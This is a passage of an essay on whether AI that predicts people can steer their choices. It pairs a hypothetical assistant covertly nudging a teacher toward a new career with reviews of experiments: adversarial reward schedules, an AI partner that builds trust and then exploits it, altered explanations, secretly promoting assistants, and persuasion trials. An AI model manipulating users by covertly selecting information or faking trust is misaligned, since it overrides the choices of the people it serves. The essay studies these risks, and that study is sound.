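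One boy, whom the researchers call Charles, was forecast to have a grade point average of 3.15 out of 4 but reported 1.75. During the term he reported on, he was attending an online school from the basement, where he often played video games. His mother eventually stopped this, and his grades recovered. The forecast used information collected by the time he was nine, before any of this had happened. A girl called Hennessey was forecast to get 2.71 but got 1.25. She had answered on the survey that she was "not very close" to her mother. This was the lowest answer available, so it could not show that they fought physically or that her mother sometimes threw her out of the house.

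Records of more children would reduce learning error but not irreducible error. Adding more facts about each child reduces irreducible error, but it can make learning harder because the number of possible combinations grows so quickly. Thirty yes-or-no facts have more than a billion possible combinations, so a model would have few or no examples of most of them.

The Challenge is weaker evidence against steering than it might seem, because its forecasts had to cover six years without an update. Lundberg and colleagues suggest that predictability, though generally low, might be higher over very short periods, such as a day. An assistant steering Ruth could update its forecasts every day, as a satnav recalculates after a wrong turn.

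### Which limits would remain

Better models and more training data would reduce learning error, and an assistant with access to Ruth's messages would have a lot of information that a survey leaves out. Learning error and missing information are practical limits, and both will probably weaken as people use AI in more parts of their lives.

People's inconsistency is harder to overcome. Suppose Ruth would say yes to some question on 80% of days and no on the others, for no discoverable reason. Her answers on two random days would match only 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), but a model that always predicted yes would be right 80% of the time. A model can therefore predict a person's answers more accurately than the person repeats them, although no model could exceed 80% in this case. If her answer instead depended on how well she had slept, a model with data from her sleep tracker could do better.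 It is unclear how much human inconsistency has causes that a device could measure.

Some circumstances may be chaotic, meaning that tiny differences grow until they change the result. If errors in a forecast doubled every day, measuring the starting situation a thousand times more precisely would extend the forecast by only about ten days. Whether human lives are chaotic in this strict sense is an open question. But a couple might meet only because a train was late, and five years earlier, no realistic amount of data about either of them would have let anyone predict their marriage. Chance events like this are a much bigger obstacle to forecasting Ruth's next decade than her next evening.

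A person who hears a forecast can also defy it. If Ruth always does the opposite of what anyone says she will do, nobody can correctly tell her whether she is about to order tea or coffee, no matter how much they know about her or how good AI becomes. But the forecaster can avoid this problem by keeping the forecast secret, as Ruth's assistant does. A company that knew how contrary she was could even push her to leave teaching by telling her that she would never dare.

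### From forecasts to response models

A model that forecasts Ruth's choices well can still be poor at predicting how much a message would change them, and vice versa. Suppose a model forecasts the chance that she will go to the insurance firm's open evening, with and without her classmate's post, and both forecasts are off by 10 percentage points. If both are 10 points too high, the errors cancel and the model gets the effect of the post exactly right. If the errors are unrelated, its estimate of the effect will typically be off by about 14 points.

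Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, tested three language models on data from an experiment with 59,508 people in 62 countries, which had tried 11 ways of changing people's views and behaviour on climate. The language models simulated individual answers almost as closely as simple statistical models trained on real answers, and both were off by roughly 25 points out of 100. But the language models' estimates of the average effect of each approach were off by about 9 points, twice as much as the statistical models' estimates. Showing the language models examples from similar people made their simulated answers more realistic but made their estimates of the effects worse in eight cases out of nine.

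The language models did particularly badly on behaviour. The correlation between believing in climate change and taking action in the experiment was 0.11 among the real participants, but 0.39 among one model's simulated people. When Li and Ji rewrote messages to argue for the opposite view, the model's forecasts of beliefs generally moved in the right direction, but its forecasts of action showed no clear pattern. All three models were small and from older generations, so newer ones may do better. Park and colleagues' simulations with Claude Opus 5.5 ranked the effects of five experiments almost correctly, but typically made them about five times too large. Vivalt got much more accurate sizes by asking for the average effect directly instead of simulating people one at a time.

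So the newest AI models can be useful response models for groups. None of these studies measured whether a model can predict which message would work on which person. Nobody can see what Ruth would have done on the same Sunday night if the assistant had shown her the article about salaries, so researchers cannot directly check a forecast of her individual response. They could have a model choose a message for each person, then randomly give some people their own message and others one chosen for someone else. Suppose a large group had equal numbers of people like Ruth, Tom and Aisha. With a perfect response model, 80% of those given their own message would come to the open evening, compared with 50% of those given someone else's. If the model could predict only how people respond on average, the two percentages would be the same.

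## How far has AI steered people in experiments?

In the most direct test of steering, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (*Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, 2020) built an AI system that tried to make people prefer one of two on-screen buttons, although both held the same number of rewards.

### Two buttons

Each participant chose 100 times between a square on the left of the screen and one on the right. Before each choice, the system decided which squares, if any, would earn a reward. Participants then saw the result only for the square they picked, with a smiley face for a reward and a sad face for none. The system had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each side, so it couldn't steer people by rewarding only one side.

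A system like this learns by trial and error over a huge number of games, which would take far too long with real people, so the researchers trained it against a simulated player. They first fitted a small neural network to the choices of 484 people who had played the game with ordinary rewards. This network used a player's past choices and rewards to estimate which square they would pick next. The researchers then trained a second network to place the rewards in games against the first, giving it a point whenever the simulated player picked the target square. Finally, 157 new people played the game while the first network tracked their choices and the second used this information to place the next rewards.

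The new participants picked the target 70% of the time on average, compared with 50% for an even split. Left and right are interchangeable, so the system could presumably have steered about 70% of choices to either square. The share of choices going to a given square would then range from about 30% to about 70%, a gap of 40 points.

Simulations showed some of the system's tactics. At first, it often put rewards on the target. Once a player had settled on the target, it put rewards on the other square, where the player didn't see them. If the player switched to the other square, it briefly put rewards on the target more often. Some simulated players tended to return to the target after trying the other square and winning nothing, so the system put a reward on the other square just after they had left it. Every face correctly reported the result of a choice. The system steered people by controlling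 which true results they saw, much as Ruth's assistant does with its posts.

The quality of the response model made a big difference. The researchers trained another version of the system against Q-learning, a standard formula for how people and animals learn from rewards. When tested against the network fitted to real people, this version got only 58% of choices for the target, while the version trained on that network got 76%. This 18-point gap is the study's best evidence that better prediction gives more power to steer, although both figures come from simulated players, and real people were somewhat harder to steer.

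The experiment can't show how much of the system's influence came from general patterns in people's behavior and how much came from data about each player. The researchers could have tested this by giving some participants a sequence of rewards that the system had chosen for another player.

### Mistakes and trust

Dezfouli and colleagues used the same method in two other games. In one, participants pressed the space bar when they saw a common shape, such as an orange circle, and held back when they saw a rare one, such as a blue triangle. The system controlled only the order of the 350 shapes, 10% of which had to be rare. It had learned from a model of 770 earlier players and received no information about the person playing. The 139 participants who played against it made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random. The system put more of the rare shapes near the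 end, when people's attention slipped, but spread them out enough to keep people from becoming alert.

Two extra slips of the thumb have little to do with self-determination, because people don't decide to make them. But the result suggests that a system can influence a group without knowing anything about its individual members.

The other game involved trust. In each of ten rounds, a participant received 20 units of money and could invest any part of it with a partner. The experimenters tripled the investment, and the partner chose how much to send back. The researchers collected data from 232 people whose partner repaid them at random, then used it to train AI partners with different goals. One was trained to earn as much as possible. Playing with 209 people, it made high repayments at first to win their trust, then cut them sharply and returned nothing in the last round. It earned significantly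 more than a partner repaying at random would have.

A second AI partner tried to make both players' total earnings equal. In games with 155 people, it left a smaller gap than random repayments or the selfish partner did. But it could do this only by getting people to invest more. If an investor puts in 4 units, she keeps 16 and the partner receives 12, so no repayment can make them equal. If she invests 10, the partner receives 30 and can return 10, which leaves both with 20. Like the selfish partner, the fair partner therefore began with generous repayments to build trust, and an investor might have struggled to tell the two apart in the early rounds.

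The fair partner is a small example of the well-meaning assistant described earlier. Most people would rather deal with it than with the selfish partner, but the researchers chose the fair outcome and the investors had no say.

### Models against intuition

The two-button game came from a competition that Dan and Loewenstein (2019) announced in *From choice architecture to choice engineering*. It was meant to test whether teams could influence people more effectively with mathematical models of choice than with psychological rules of thumb. Teams could submit either a fixed schedule of rewards or a program that adapted to each player. There are about 6 × 10⁴⁶ possible fixed schedules, far too many to try on people, but a team with a good model can search for the best ones by computer.

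Steering people with the wrong model of how they choose can be less effective than using no model. In Dan and Loewenstein's simulations, players chose the target 64% of the time under a fixed schedule designed for the right model of the player. They chose it 55% of the time under a simple schedule based on the importance of first impressions, and 53% under one designed for the wrong model.

The organisers then tested the entries on 3,521 people. Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein (2025), in *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models*, concluded that the quantitative approach was the most successful. According to Hebrew University's *Beyond intuition* (2025), the best schedule relied on a model called CATIE, which combines habits such as following trends, repeating earlier choices and exploring. That schedule beat those based on Q-learning and those based on intuition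 alone.

Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025) give a different account in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*. They report that their adaptive program, which they designed from a hunch about human nature, beat every other entry, fixed or adaptive, with an average of 69.8% for the target. The two accounts are compatible if CATIE's victory was among the fixed schedules. Even there, the mathematical model may have had only a slight advantage. *Behind RaCaS* describes an intuitive fixed schedule by the same team that got about 64% and did not differ significantly from the winner of the fixed track.

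Shani-Narkiss and colleagues suspected that people like to find patterns. When they tested earlier designs on coworkers, players kept saying they had worked out the logic. Their program therefore rewarded every second press of the target button, then every third, and later every fourth and fifth. If a player tried the other button, the pattern stopped and resumed only when she committed to the target again. The program also put the other button's rewards where she was unlikely to find them. The researchers can't say whether players stayed with the target because they enjoyed predicting the rewards, felt in control or disliked risk.

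So a program built on a simple psychological idea did about as well as Dezfouli and colleagues' neural networks, although the comparison is rough because they were tested in separate experiments. Steering may need less sophisticated prediction than the argument assumes. But in this game at least, it remains unproven that a detailed response model can do much more than a good psychologist working with a programmer. The adaptive program beat the best fixed schedule by about five points, which may roughly indicate how much reacting to each player helped, though the program and the schedule also differed in other ways.

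The stakes were tiny, since participants earned 40 cents for taking part and one cent for every reward. Among those who faced the pattern-based program, people who divided their choices roughly evenly won 28 rewards on average and the rest won 24.6. Being steered therefore cost people about three cents, which few would think hard to save. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis of nudges that found an average effect of only 0.04 standard deviations, almost nothing, after correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results. Their own program had an effect of 1.16 standard deviations. A large effect in a simple game with hidden rules may therefore be a poor guide to how far AI could steer decisions that people care about and can discuss with others.

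### Detecting a rigged schedule

In *Attractor Inversion* (2026), George, Iyer and colleagues tried to work out what adversarial rewards do to people and how an outsider could detect such rewards. They fitted neural networks to people's behaviour in the two-button and space-bar games. Each network had only four internal units, few enough for researchers to calculate where someone's preference would settle if the same thing kept happening to them.

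Under ordinary rewards, a player who kept pressing one button and winning nothing would come to slightly prefer the other. Under an adversarial schedule, the same run of losses would leave her strongly preferring the losing button. If the reported values are the log odds of pressing that button, her chance of choosing it would be about 44% under ordinary rewards and about 75% under the adversarial schedule. According to a second summary of *Attractor Inversion*, reactions to winning did not change significantly in this game, so the system seems to have worked mainly by teaching people to disregard losses.

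About 36% of players resisted. The researchers found that players' behaviour beforehand predicted their susceptibility, with a correlation of −0.60, but some of this may be a statistical artefact. If susceptibility means how far a player's preference moved, those who started lowest would look the most susceptible even if the system brought everyone to the same place, because they had the furthest to move. Knowing who is susceptible to one method is also less useful for steering people than knowing which method would work on whom.

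George and colleagues turn their analysis into an audit. An auditor would fit one of these small networks to each user's activity log, calculate where the user's preference would end up after repeated losses, and flag anyone outside the normal range. This might work for a gambling app, which records every press and payout. It would be much harder to apply to Ruth's assistant, because her posts and invitations aren't labelled as wins and losses, and there is no obvious normal range for how someone's interest in insurance should develop. An auditor would also need the company's logs.

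### Advice with a hidden aim

At the NeurIPS machine learning conference in 2024, Zhuoyan Li and Ming Yin reported an experiment closer to everyday use of AI. They first modelled how people combine an AI's recommendation with its explanation when making a decision, then used the model to alter the explanations so that people would decide as the researchers wanted. People's decisions moved in the intended direction whether the aim was harmful or helpful, and participants often noticed nothing odd about the explanations. This is worrying because explanations are supposed to help people judge when to trust an AI.

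Sabour and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 233 participants to discuss financial and emotional decisions with either a neutral AI assistant or one of two that secretly promoted particular options. One of these two also had a set of psychological tactics it could use. Participants who talked to either manipulative assistant moved towards the promoted options considerably more often than those who talked to the neutral one. But they only rated options in a scenario, so their choices had no real consequences for them.

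Algorithms can sometimes influence people without hiding it. In *The influence of algorithms on political and dating decisions*, an algorithm influenced political choices when it made open recommendations, and dating choices when it worked covertly. The researchers suggest that people may accept open advice about politics more readily because they see politics as more objective, but the experiment wasn't designed to test this. Requiring AI to disclose its recommendations might therefore protect people in some areas of life but not in others.

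### Arguing with an AI

Most experiments on AI persuasion measure influence in general rather than steering, because nobody asks the AI to choose its arguments using a model of how people will respond. They still show how much conversation can change people's minds.

Large trials in 2025 found that AI had substantial effects on people's political views. A team led by Kobi Hackenburg, a researcher at Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, tested 19 language models on 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 people. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and giving it better instructions made it up to 27% more persuasive. Lin and colleagues had AI models argue for candidates in national elections. In the United States, a model supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about four points towards her on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, the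 effects on opposing voters were about ten points. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), which reviews both trials, concludes that the models persuaded people mainly by giving them relevant facts and evidence.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) then tested AI against skilled human persuaders in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Their four experiments covered 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it for about 14 minutes with a human or an AI, without being told which, and rated it again. The table compares each group of human persuaders with a control group that chatted about a non-political topic, and then with AI.

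| Human persuaders | Change in agreement (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Four of the 56 debaters were world champions. The debaters chose the proposals they thought they could argue for best, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Before the second experiment, 43 of them spent another eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place. Even so, none of the researchers' 318 estimates for individual human persuaders in the first two experiments was higher than the AI's average.

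AI's advantage came from speed and volume. It wrote 294 words per message with almost no delay, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, and the restricted one made about 12. Across the types of persuader, the number of such claims correlated closely with persuasiveness. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and participants could hardly tell when a persuader was making things up.

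A 13-point shift in a quarter of an hour is large, but the AI didn't determine what people thought. Among participants who began by opposing a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human. Just over half of the opponents who talked to AI still didn't support the proposal. The AI also argued only for the proposals the debaters had picked, and it may be much harder to persuade people of the opposite view.

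Each participant also heard from one persuader at a time, with nobody arguing the other side, whereas a voter in a real campaign hears from several parties, her family and the news. A rival AI could respond with 37 claims of its own. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that AI may struggle to reach people, and that few people outside a paid study will discuss a policy with a stranger for 14 minutes. People might also be more resistant if they knew they were reading AI-generated messages, but an earlier study the researchers cite found that labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive.

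### Does it help to know the person?

The argument that AI could end self-determination depends on AI having more influence over people the more it knows about them. Evidence for this is mixed. According to *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Matz and colleagues (2024) found that AI-written messages were significantly more persuasive when the AI tailored them to the reader's psychological profile. But the much larger trial by Hackenburg's team in 2025 found only small gains from personalising. In the comparison with experts, the researchers instructed AI to supply information about the policy, so detailed knowledge of each participant probably contributed little to its lead over the experts.

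Making many claims may partly compensate for not knowing the person being persuaded. Suppose Ruth would change her mind about a tax only if she heard how it affects school budgets. A persuader with room for one argument has to know this about her, but one that makes 37 claims will probably mention school budgets anyway. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest this as one of several explanations for why more claims persuade more people. The same effect might also explain why tailoring helped with short messages but added little in long conversations, though nobody has tested this.

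Using more arguments would not help if some of them put people off. The article about salaries would make Ruth less likely to go to the open evening, so an assistant that showed her everything it had might leave her no more likely to go than before. The assistant can also put only one item at the top of her feed, and has only one Sunday night after a bad week in which to reach her. In these cases it has to choose what to show her, so a good model of how she would respond becomes more useful.

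Evidence that people differ enough for tailoring to matter is limited. Hackenburg and colleagues checked whether 14 characteristics, including political and psychological ones, changed the size of AI's lead over human persuaders. Only two clearly did. The lead was larger among people who initially agreed less with the proposal and among those who knew less about it. But this comparison can't show whether different people need different arguments, as Ruth, Tom and Aisha did.

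A psychological profile also contains far less than Ruth's assistant knows. Questionnaires added little to the digital twins' accuracy on new material, so it isn't surprising that basing messages on a profile sometimes makes them little more persuasive. Several years of someone's messages, searches and purchases might add much more, but the trials so far have barely tested this.

### From opinions to actions

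Changing someone's opinion doesn't necessarily change what they do. Hackenburg and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which AI's effects on attitudes and behaviour could be unrelated. In that experiment, conversations packed with information were less effective at getting people to take political action. If that holds more widely, an AI could convince Ruth that insurance is a good career without getting her to apply.

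Their fourth experiment therefore measured real donations. Each participant received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 professional canvassers. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. This time, the researchers told the AI to explain what individual donations achieve. Compared with a control group, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence. The AI persuaded more people to donate, and those who donated gave more.

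This is better evidence than a rating on a scale, since people gave up money they could have kept. But the money was a bonus they had only just received, and most people already think well of children's charities. Giving away another 15 pence is also a much smaller decision than changing jobs. Hackenburg and colleagues say the results may differ for votes, large donations or decisions about health.

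### How long it lasts

The researchers followed up with the participants in September 2026. Between five and ten months after their conversations, 2,782 people rated the policies again. Among them, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Participants in the donation experiment received another £1 about four and a half months after their conversations, and neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

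So one conversation with an AI has a small lasting effect, but the effect of a thousand is harder to estimate. If the lasting effects simply added up, seven conversations would produce a permanent shift about as large as the temporary shift from the first. But later conversations might only repeat earlier arguments, or make the person suspicious. The effect of repeated conversations matters a great deal because people talk to their assistants every day, but Hackenburg and colleagues leave it to future research.

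Influence doesn't have to last if it comes at the right moment. A voter who changes her mind the week after an election has still cast her vote. Ruth's assistant would only need her to be enthusiastic about insurance until she had signed the contract and quit her job at the school.

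## Does being predicted, by itself, make a choice less free?

The systems that steered people in experiments all acted on them, for example by moving rewards or supplying arguments. An older worry is that prediction alone could take away a person's freedom, even if the predictor never used the prediction. Theologians have discussed this worry for centuries, because many believed God already knew everything people would do.

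### God's foreknowledge

Suppose God believed yesterday that Ruth will answer her phone at nine tomorrow morning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Foreknowledge and Free Will* (2004) sets out an argument that she will not answer it freely, which runs roughly as follows:

1. God cannot be mistaken, so if God believed that Ruth will answer, she will.
2. Nobody can now do anything about what God believed yesterday.
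3. If nobody can do anything about one fact, and that fact guarantees another, nobody can do anything about the other fact either.
4. So Ruth cannot do anything except answer.
5. Someone who cannot do otherwise does not act freely.

Philosophers agree that the conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who believes in both foreknowledge and freedom has to reject a premise. William of Ockham denied that God's past beliefs are fixed in the way the argument requires. Augustine arguably denied that acting freely requires being able to do otherwise.

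The argument depends on God being unable to make mistakes. If a friend expects Ruth to answer the phone because she always does, the friend may be right, but Ruth could still have let it ring. Like the friend, even an AI that was right 999 times in 1,000 could be wrong this time, so the argument doesn't show that its forecast forces Ruth to do anything.

In the thirteenth century, Thomas Aquinas argued in *De veritate* that God must know what people will do, since otherwise God could not watch over human affairs. But he also argued that people's acts cannot all happen by necessity, because that would destroy free choice and make advice pointless and punishment unjust.

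In the *Summa Theologiae* article *Whether the knowledge of God is of future contingent things*, he argued that God is outside time and sees every moment at once, as someone on a hill sees everyone on the road below, while a traveller can't see the people behind him. Someone who sees Socrates sitting can be certain that he is sitting, but seeing him doesn't force him to sit. Boethius had given a similar answer in the sixth century. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought that God does not, strictly speaking, know anything ahead of time.

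Aquinas also pointed out that "everything known by God must necessarily be" has two meanings. One is that, necessarily, if God knows Ruth will answer, she will, which is true. The other is that she will answer by necessity, which doesn't follow. This distinction can't defeat the argument by itself, because if God's belief is already part of the past, nobody can change it, and so it seems that nobody can change what Ruth will do either. Aquinas therefore also needed God to be outside time. Prophecy is a problem for this solution, because a prophet who announces on Monday what Ruth will do on Tuesday brings God's knowledge back into time.

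Aquinas contrasted God's vision of an event with knowledge of it through its causes. He thought the second kind of knowledge could only be conjecture when the causes might lead to more than one result. An AI that forecasts Ruth's behaviour from her messages can only conjecture in this sense.

### Determinism and prediction

Mitelut began *Agency engineering* with a modern version of the question, whether someone still has agency if another agent can predict what they will do next. He wrote that Aquinas's answer was essentially yes, mostly because God was not interested in interfering. But in the *Summa*, God's knowledge is the first cause of whatever God knows, so God is far more involved in people's lives than any AI company is in its users' lives. Aquinas thought that people's acts were still not necessary, because their immediate causes could have gone either way. He compared them to a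 plant's germination, which depends on the plant as well as on the sun.

A reader called TAG replied to Mitelut on the forum LessWrong that determinism, not prediction, threatens free will. A perfect predictor could exist only in a deterministic universe, where earlier events and the laws of nature fix everything that happens later. If this makes people unfree, a perfect predictor would only reveal that they were unfree already.

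To test this reply, suppose a machine in a locked room prints "tea" at seven, and Ruth chooses tea at eight. Without the machine, and with everything else the same, including her thirst, her tastes and the drinks on offer, she would still choose tea. If that choice would be free, it is hard to see how a printout that affected nothing could make it unfree, so TAG seems to be right on this point.

But accurate prediction doesn't require determinism. A forecaster could be right about 90% of Ruth's choices even if some of what happens in her brain is random. Philosophers also disagree about whether determinism would make people unfree. Mitelut cites a survey in which about 60% of professional philosophers were compatibilists, who think it would not.

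Being predictable can even be a sign of self-determination. Ruth's friends are almost certain that she would refuse a bribe to raise a pupil's exam mark. They can predict this because they know what she cares about, and that is what would determine her choice. She would not have more control over her life if nobody could guess whether she would take the money.

TAG's reply also leaves a practical problem. Determinism alone doesn't mean that anyone is trying to direct Ruth's career, but a company that can forecast her reactions might be. TAG acknowledged this by separating the theoretical question of whether free will exists from the practical question of how powerful AI might affect people's agency. TAG added that prediction is only one of the tools an AI could use to manipulate people.

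### Unpredictability in principle

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson makes the strongest case that predictability itself matters, in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013). He focuses on what he calls Knightian freedom, after the economist Frank Knight, who wrote about uncertainty that nobody can express as a probability. A gambler can't predict where a roulette ball will land, but he knows the chance of each number. If people have Knightian freedom, no amount of measurement would let an outsider work out even the correct probabilities for some of their actions. According to Science News' *Finding a quantum way to make free will possible*, Aaronson believes Knightian freedom is necessary for free will but not sufficient.

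He thinks that a machine that always predicted the correct probabilities would threaten freedom as much as one that always predicted choices with certainty. If the most anyone could ever predict was a 70% chance that Ruth would choose tea, her choice would resemble the decay of a radioactive atom, which nobody calls free even though it is random.

Aaronson finds it hard to see why anyone would still credit a person with free will if a machine let outsiders predict everything that person did. Ruth, for example, could base a decision on anything she liked, such as whether the name of a childhood friend has an even number of letters. To predict her reliably, the machine would need a simulation of her so detailed that it would in effect be another Ruth. Aaronson separates "weak" compatibilists, who think people could be free under deterministic laws, from "strong" ones, who think people could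 be free even if such a machine existed.

Whether anyone could build the machine depends partly on physics. Quantum mechanics makes it impossible to copy an unknown quantum state perfectly. Aaronson speculates that some states left over from the beginning of the universe might affect people's brains, and that nobody could measure these states well enough to predict their effects. Scientific American's *Free Will and Quantum Clones* notes that if quantum effects matter little in the brain, a computer could predict most of a person's decisions.

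One objection is that advertisers already predict people all too well. Aaronson replies that everybody is partly predictable, and that what matters is whether prediction could ever be complete. Another objection is that being unpredictable doesn't make something free. If an AI program based its decisions partly on the movements of a gerbil in a box, the gerbil would make the program harder to predict but would hardly make it free, and unpredictable quantum states in a brain might not make a person free either. Aaronson answers that an engineer could replace the gerbil with a random number generator and leave the program intact, whereas in a brain there may be no clear way to separate the unpredictable part from the rest of the person.

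That reply explains how unpredictability could belong to a person, but not why freedom would require it. Scientific American's answer to Aaronson is that a predictable person can still be free, as he himself admits. The bribe example supports this answer. If a quantum state from the early universe had made it impossible to predict whether Ruth would take the money, her decision would have depended less on her values and more on something she never chose and couldn't examine. What happens can depend on her considered choices whether or not an outsider could predict them.

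The physics could still matter in practice, because a company with a perfect copy of Ruth on its servers could try a thousand posts on the copy, then show her whichever one worked. If Aaronson's speculation is correct, nobody will ever make such a copy. But this would offer her little protection, since an assistant can steer people with a much cruder model.

### Two boxes and a predictor

Believing that a choice has been predicted might affect it, even if the prediction itself does not. Naito and Shirado (2026) tested this in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, using Newcomb's problem, a puzzle the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. In their version, Box A always contains $1, and participants can take both boxes or only Box B. An AI has supposedly predicted their choice beforehand, and Box B contains $3 only if the AI predicted that they would take Box B alone.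 The researchers tell participants that nothing they do now can change what is in the box.

| | AI predicted Box B only | AI predicted both |
|---|---|---|
| Takes Box B only | $3 | $0 |
| Takes both | $4 | $1 |

Causal reasoning favours taking both, because whatever Box B contains, taking Box A as well adds a dollar. Evidential reasoning treats the choice as evidence of what the AI predicted. If the AI is right with probability $p$ whichever option a person takes, the expected payoffs are

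$$E(\text{Box B only}) = 3p \qquad E(\text{both}) = p + 4(1-p) = 4 - 3p$$

so taking only Box B is better on this reasoning when $p$ is above two-thirds. In the usual philosophical version, with $1,000 in the first box and $1 million possible in the second, an accuracy just above 50% is enough. Philosophers still disagree about which kind of reasoning is right.

Naito and Shirado ran four studies with 1,305 participants. In the first, half of the participants saw a robot whose eyes followed their cursor and were told that an AI would predict their choice. For the other half, a spinning wheel decided what went into Box B. The second study used either an AI or a random number generator, and let some participants interact with it first. Those who interacted with the AI had eight exchanges with a chatbot based on GPT-4.1, which asked about topics such as their last expensive purchase and ended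 by claiming to know what they would do next.

| | Took only Box B, random device | Took only Box B, AI |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 26% | 41% |
| Study 2, no interaction | 15.3% | 45% |
| Study 2, after interaction | 15.3% | 42% |

Talking to the chatbot made no significant difference, so the word "AI" seems to have been enough to affect people's choices. Across both studies, the odds of giving up the sure dollar (the number who did divided by the number who didn't) were 3.39 times as high with an AI as with a random device.

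Giving up the dollar reduced the AI groups' total earnings by 10.7% if the AI always predicted Box B alone, and by 42.9% if it always predicted both. The second loss is larger because the dollar was all that anyone could then have won.

None of the studies involved real prediction. In the first, for example, the researchers programmed the "AI" to predict that everyone would choose only Box B. The results therefore show what happens when people believe in a predictor, but they don't measure how well AI can predict people.

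Naito and Shirado do not call the behaviour irrational in itself, because evidential reasoning can justify it. But participants in the second study expected the AI, on average, to predict their choice correctly about 62% of the time, below the two-thirds that this reasoning requires with these payoffs. Those who took only Box B were about as confident in the AI as those who took both. Naito and Shirado suggest that the two groups differed in whether they saw their choice as tied to the prediction. Some participants may also have doubted that the contents of Box B were fixed, which would have given them a more ordinary reason to leave the dollar.

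Belief in free will had no detectable link with what people chose. People who knew more about AI were more likely to give up the dollar, so ignorance of how AI works is a less plausible explanation for the effect.

### Jobs and repeated failures

The third study used imaginary situations closer to everyday life. In one, a company has interviewed you and already made its final decision, based on a prediction of whether you would go to interviews elsewhere. Another company you like just as much has invited you to an interview. Going can't affect the first company's decision, so if you turn the invitation down, you only lose a chance of a job. The other scenarios involved a free data coupon and a choice of freelance tasks.

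Across the three scenarios, people gave up the extra option 10.6% of the time when nobody had predicted their choice, 26.7% when an AI had and 36.6% when a human expert had. The effect is therefore not specific to AI, and some participants said that a human expert was a more acceptable source of predictions. These choices had no real consequences, but the interview scenario suggests how an employer could benefit from the effect. Ruth's school could announce that an AI had already chosen next year's promotions by predicting which teachers would stay away from other employers' open evenings. Some teachers might then stay away, even if the school had chosen the promotions at random.

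In the fourth study, 201 people played the original game five times and saw the result after each round. For half of them, the AI always predicted that they would take only Box B, and the share who did so stayed about the same. For the other half, the AI always predicted that they would take both boxes, so Box B was always empty. The share of this group who took only Box B fell over the rounds but was still 30.6% in the last round, compared with 15.3% of those who had faced a random device in the second study.

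The evidence is a bit weaker than Naito and Shirado suggest when they describe this effect as persisting through five failed predictions in a row. People had seen only four results when they made their last choice. The AI was wrong only when someone took Box B alone, so anyone who had ever taken both boxes had seen it predict correctly. The comparison group played once, in a separate study. Still, 30.6% is high for an option that would have paid nothing in any of the previous four rounds.

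The AI's accuracy across both groups rose from 50.7% to 59.2%, although its predictions never changed. People who had learned that Box B was always empty took both boxes more often, which made the prediction correct more often. Someone who saw only the accuracy figures might have concluded that the AI was learning about the players.

### Secret, disclosed and acted on

A forecast that nobody reveals or uses doesn't change the choice it predicts. If Ruth's assistant predicted her drink every morning and deleted the forecast at noon, she would drink the same thing for the same reasons. Aaronson finds secrecy less reassuring, because a forecaster could seal each prediction in an envelope and open it after she had chosen. After a year of correct predictions, Ruth might struggle to think of herself as free, but the envelopes would have changed only her opinion of the choices she had already made.

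Telling a patient a forecast about her own behavior gives her something new to respond to. If her doctor says she will probably stop taking her tablets by March, she might set an alarm and keep taking them, and the prediction will have given her more control over her health. She might also decide there is no point in trying.

Other people can also act on a forecast without telling her what it is. A bank that expects her to default may refuse her a loan, which takes away one option but leaves her to choose among the rest. Naito and Shirado's participants didn't know what the AI had predicted, but they believed that someone had already filled or emptied a box based on that prediction, and this belief was enough to change what many of them did.

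Ruth's assistant forecasts her choices and also uses those forecasts to steer her. If a second assistant had made the same forecasts but stored them without using them, it would not have affected her career.

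## If an AI arranged the choice, did the person still choose?

An obvious objection to the idea that steering ends self-determination is that Ruth did choose. She thought about the insurance job for three weeks, talked to her mother and two colleagues, and read the contract before signing it. She wanted free evenings and was happy to want them. If the firm had offered less than her school paid, she would have said no. Everything the assistant showed her was true. All choices have causes, and many careers owe something to a chance remark or a well-timed advertisement. Anyone who says Ruth's choice was not really hers has to explain what it lacked.

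### Why a steered choice can look free

Compatibilists have detailed theories of what makes a caused choice free. According to Noema's *The Nature Of Free Will In The Age Of AI*, they ask which causal chains matter for agency and responsibility.

According to the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt, people have free will when the desire that makes them act is the one they want to act on. *Frankfurt's Compatibilism*, by Sider, defines a first-order desire as a desire to do something, such as take a drug, and a second-order desire as a desire to have a certain first-order desire. A person's will is whichever desire makes her act. An unwilling addict wants the drug and takes it, even though he wants a different desire to determine what he does. Teaching notes from Pomona College quote Frankfurt's remark that such an addict can say he is moved by "a force other than his own".

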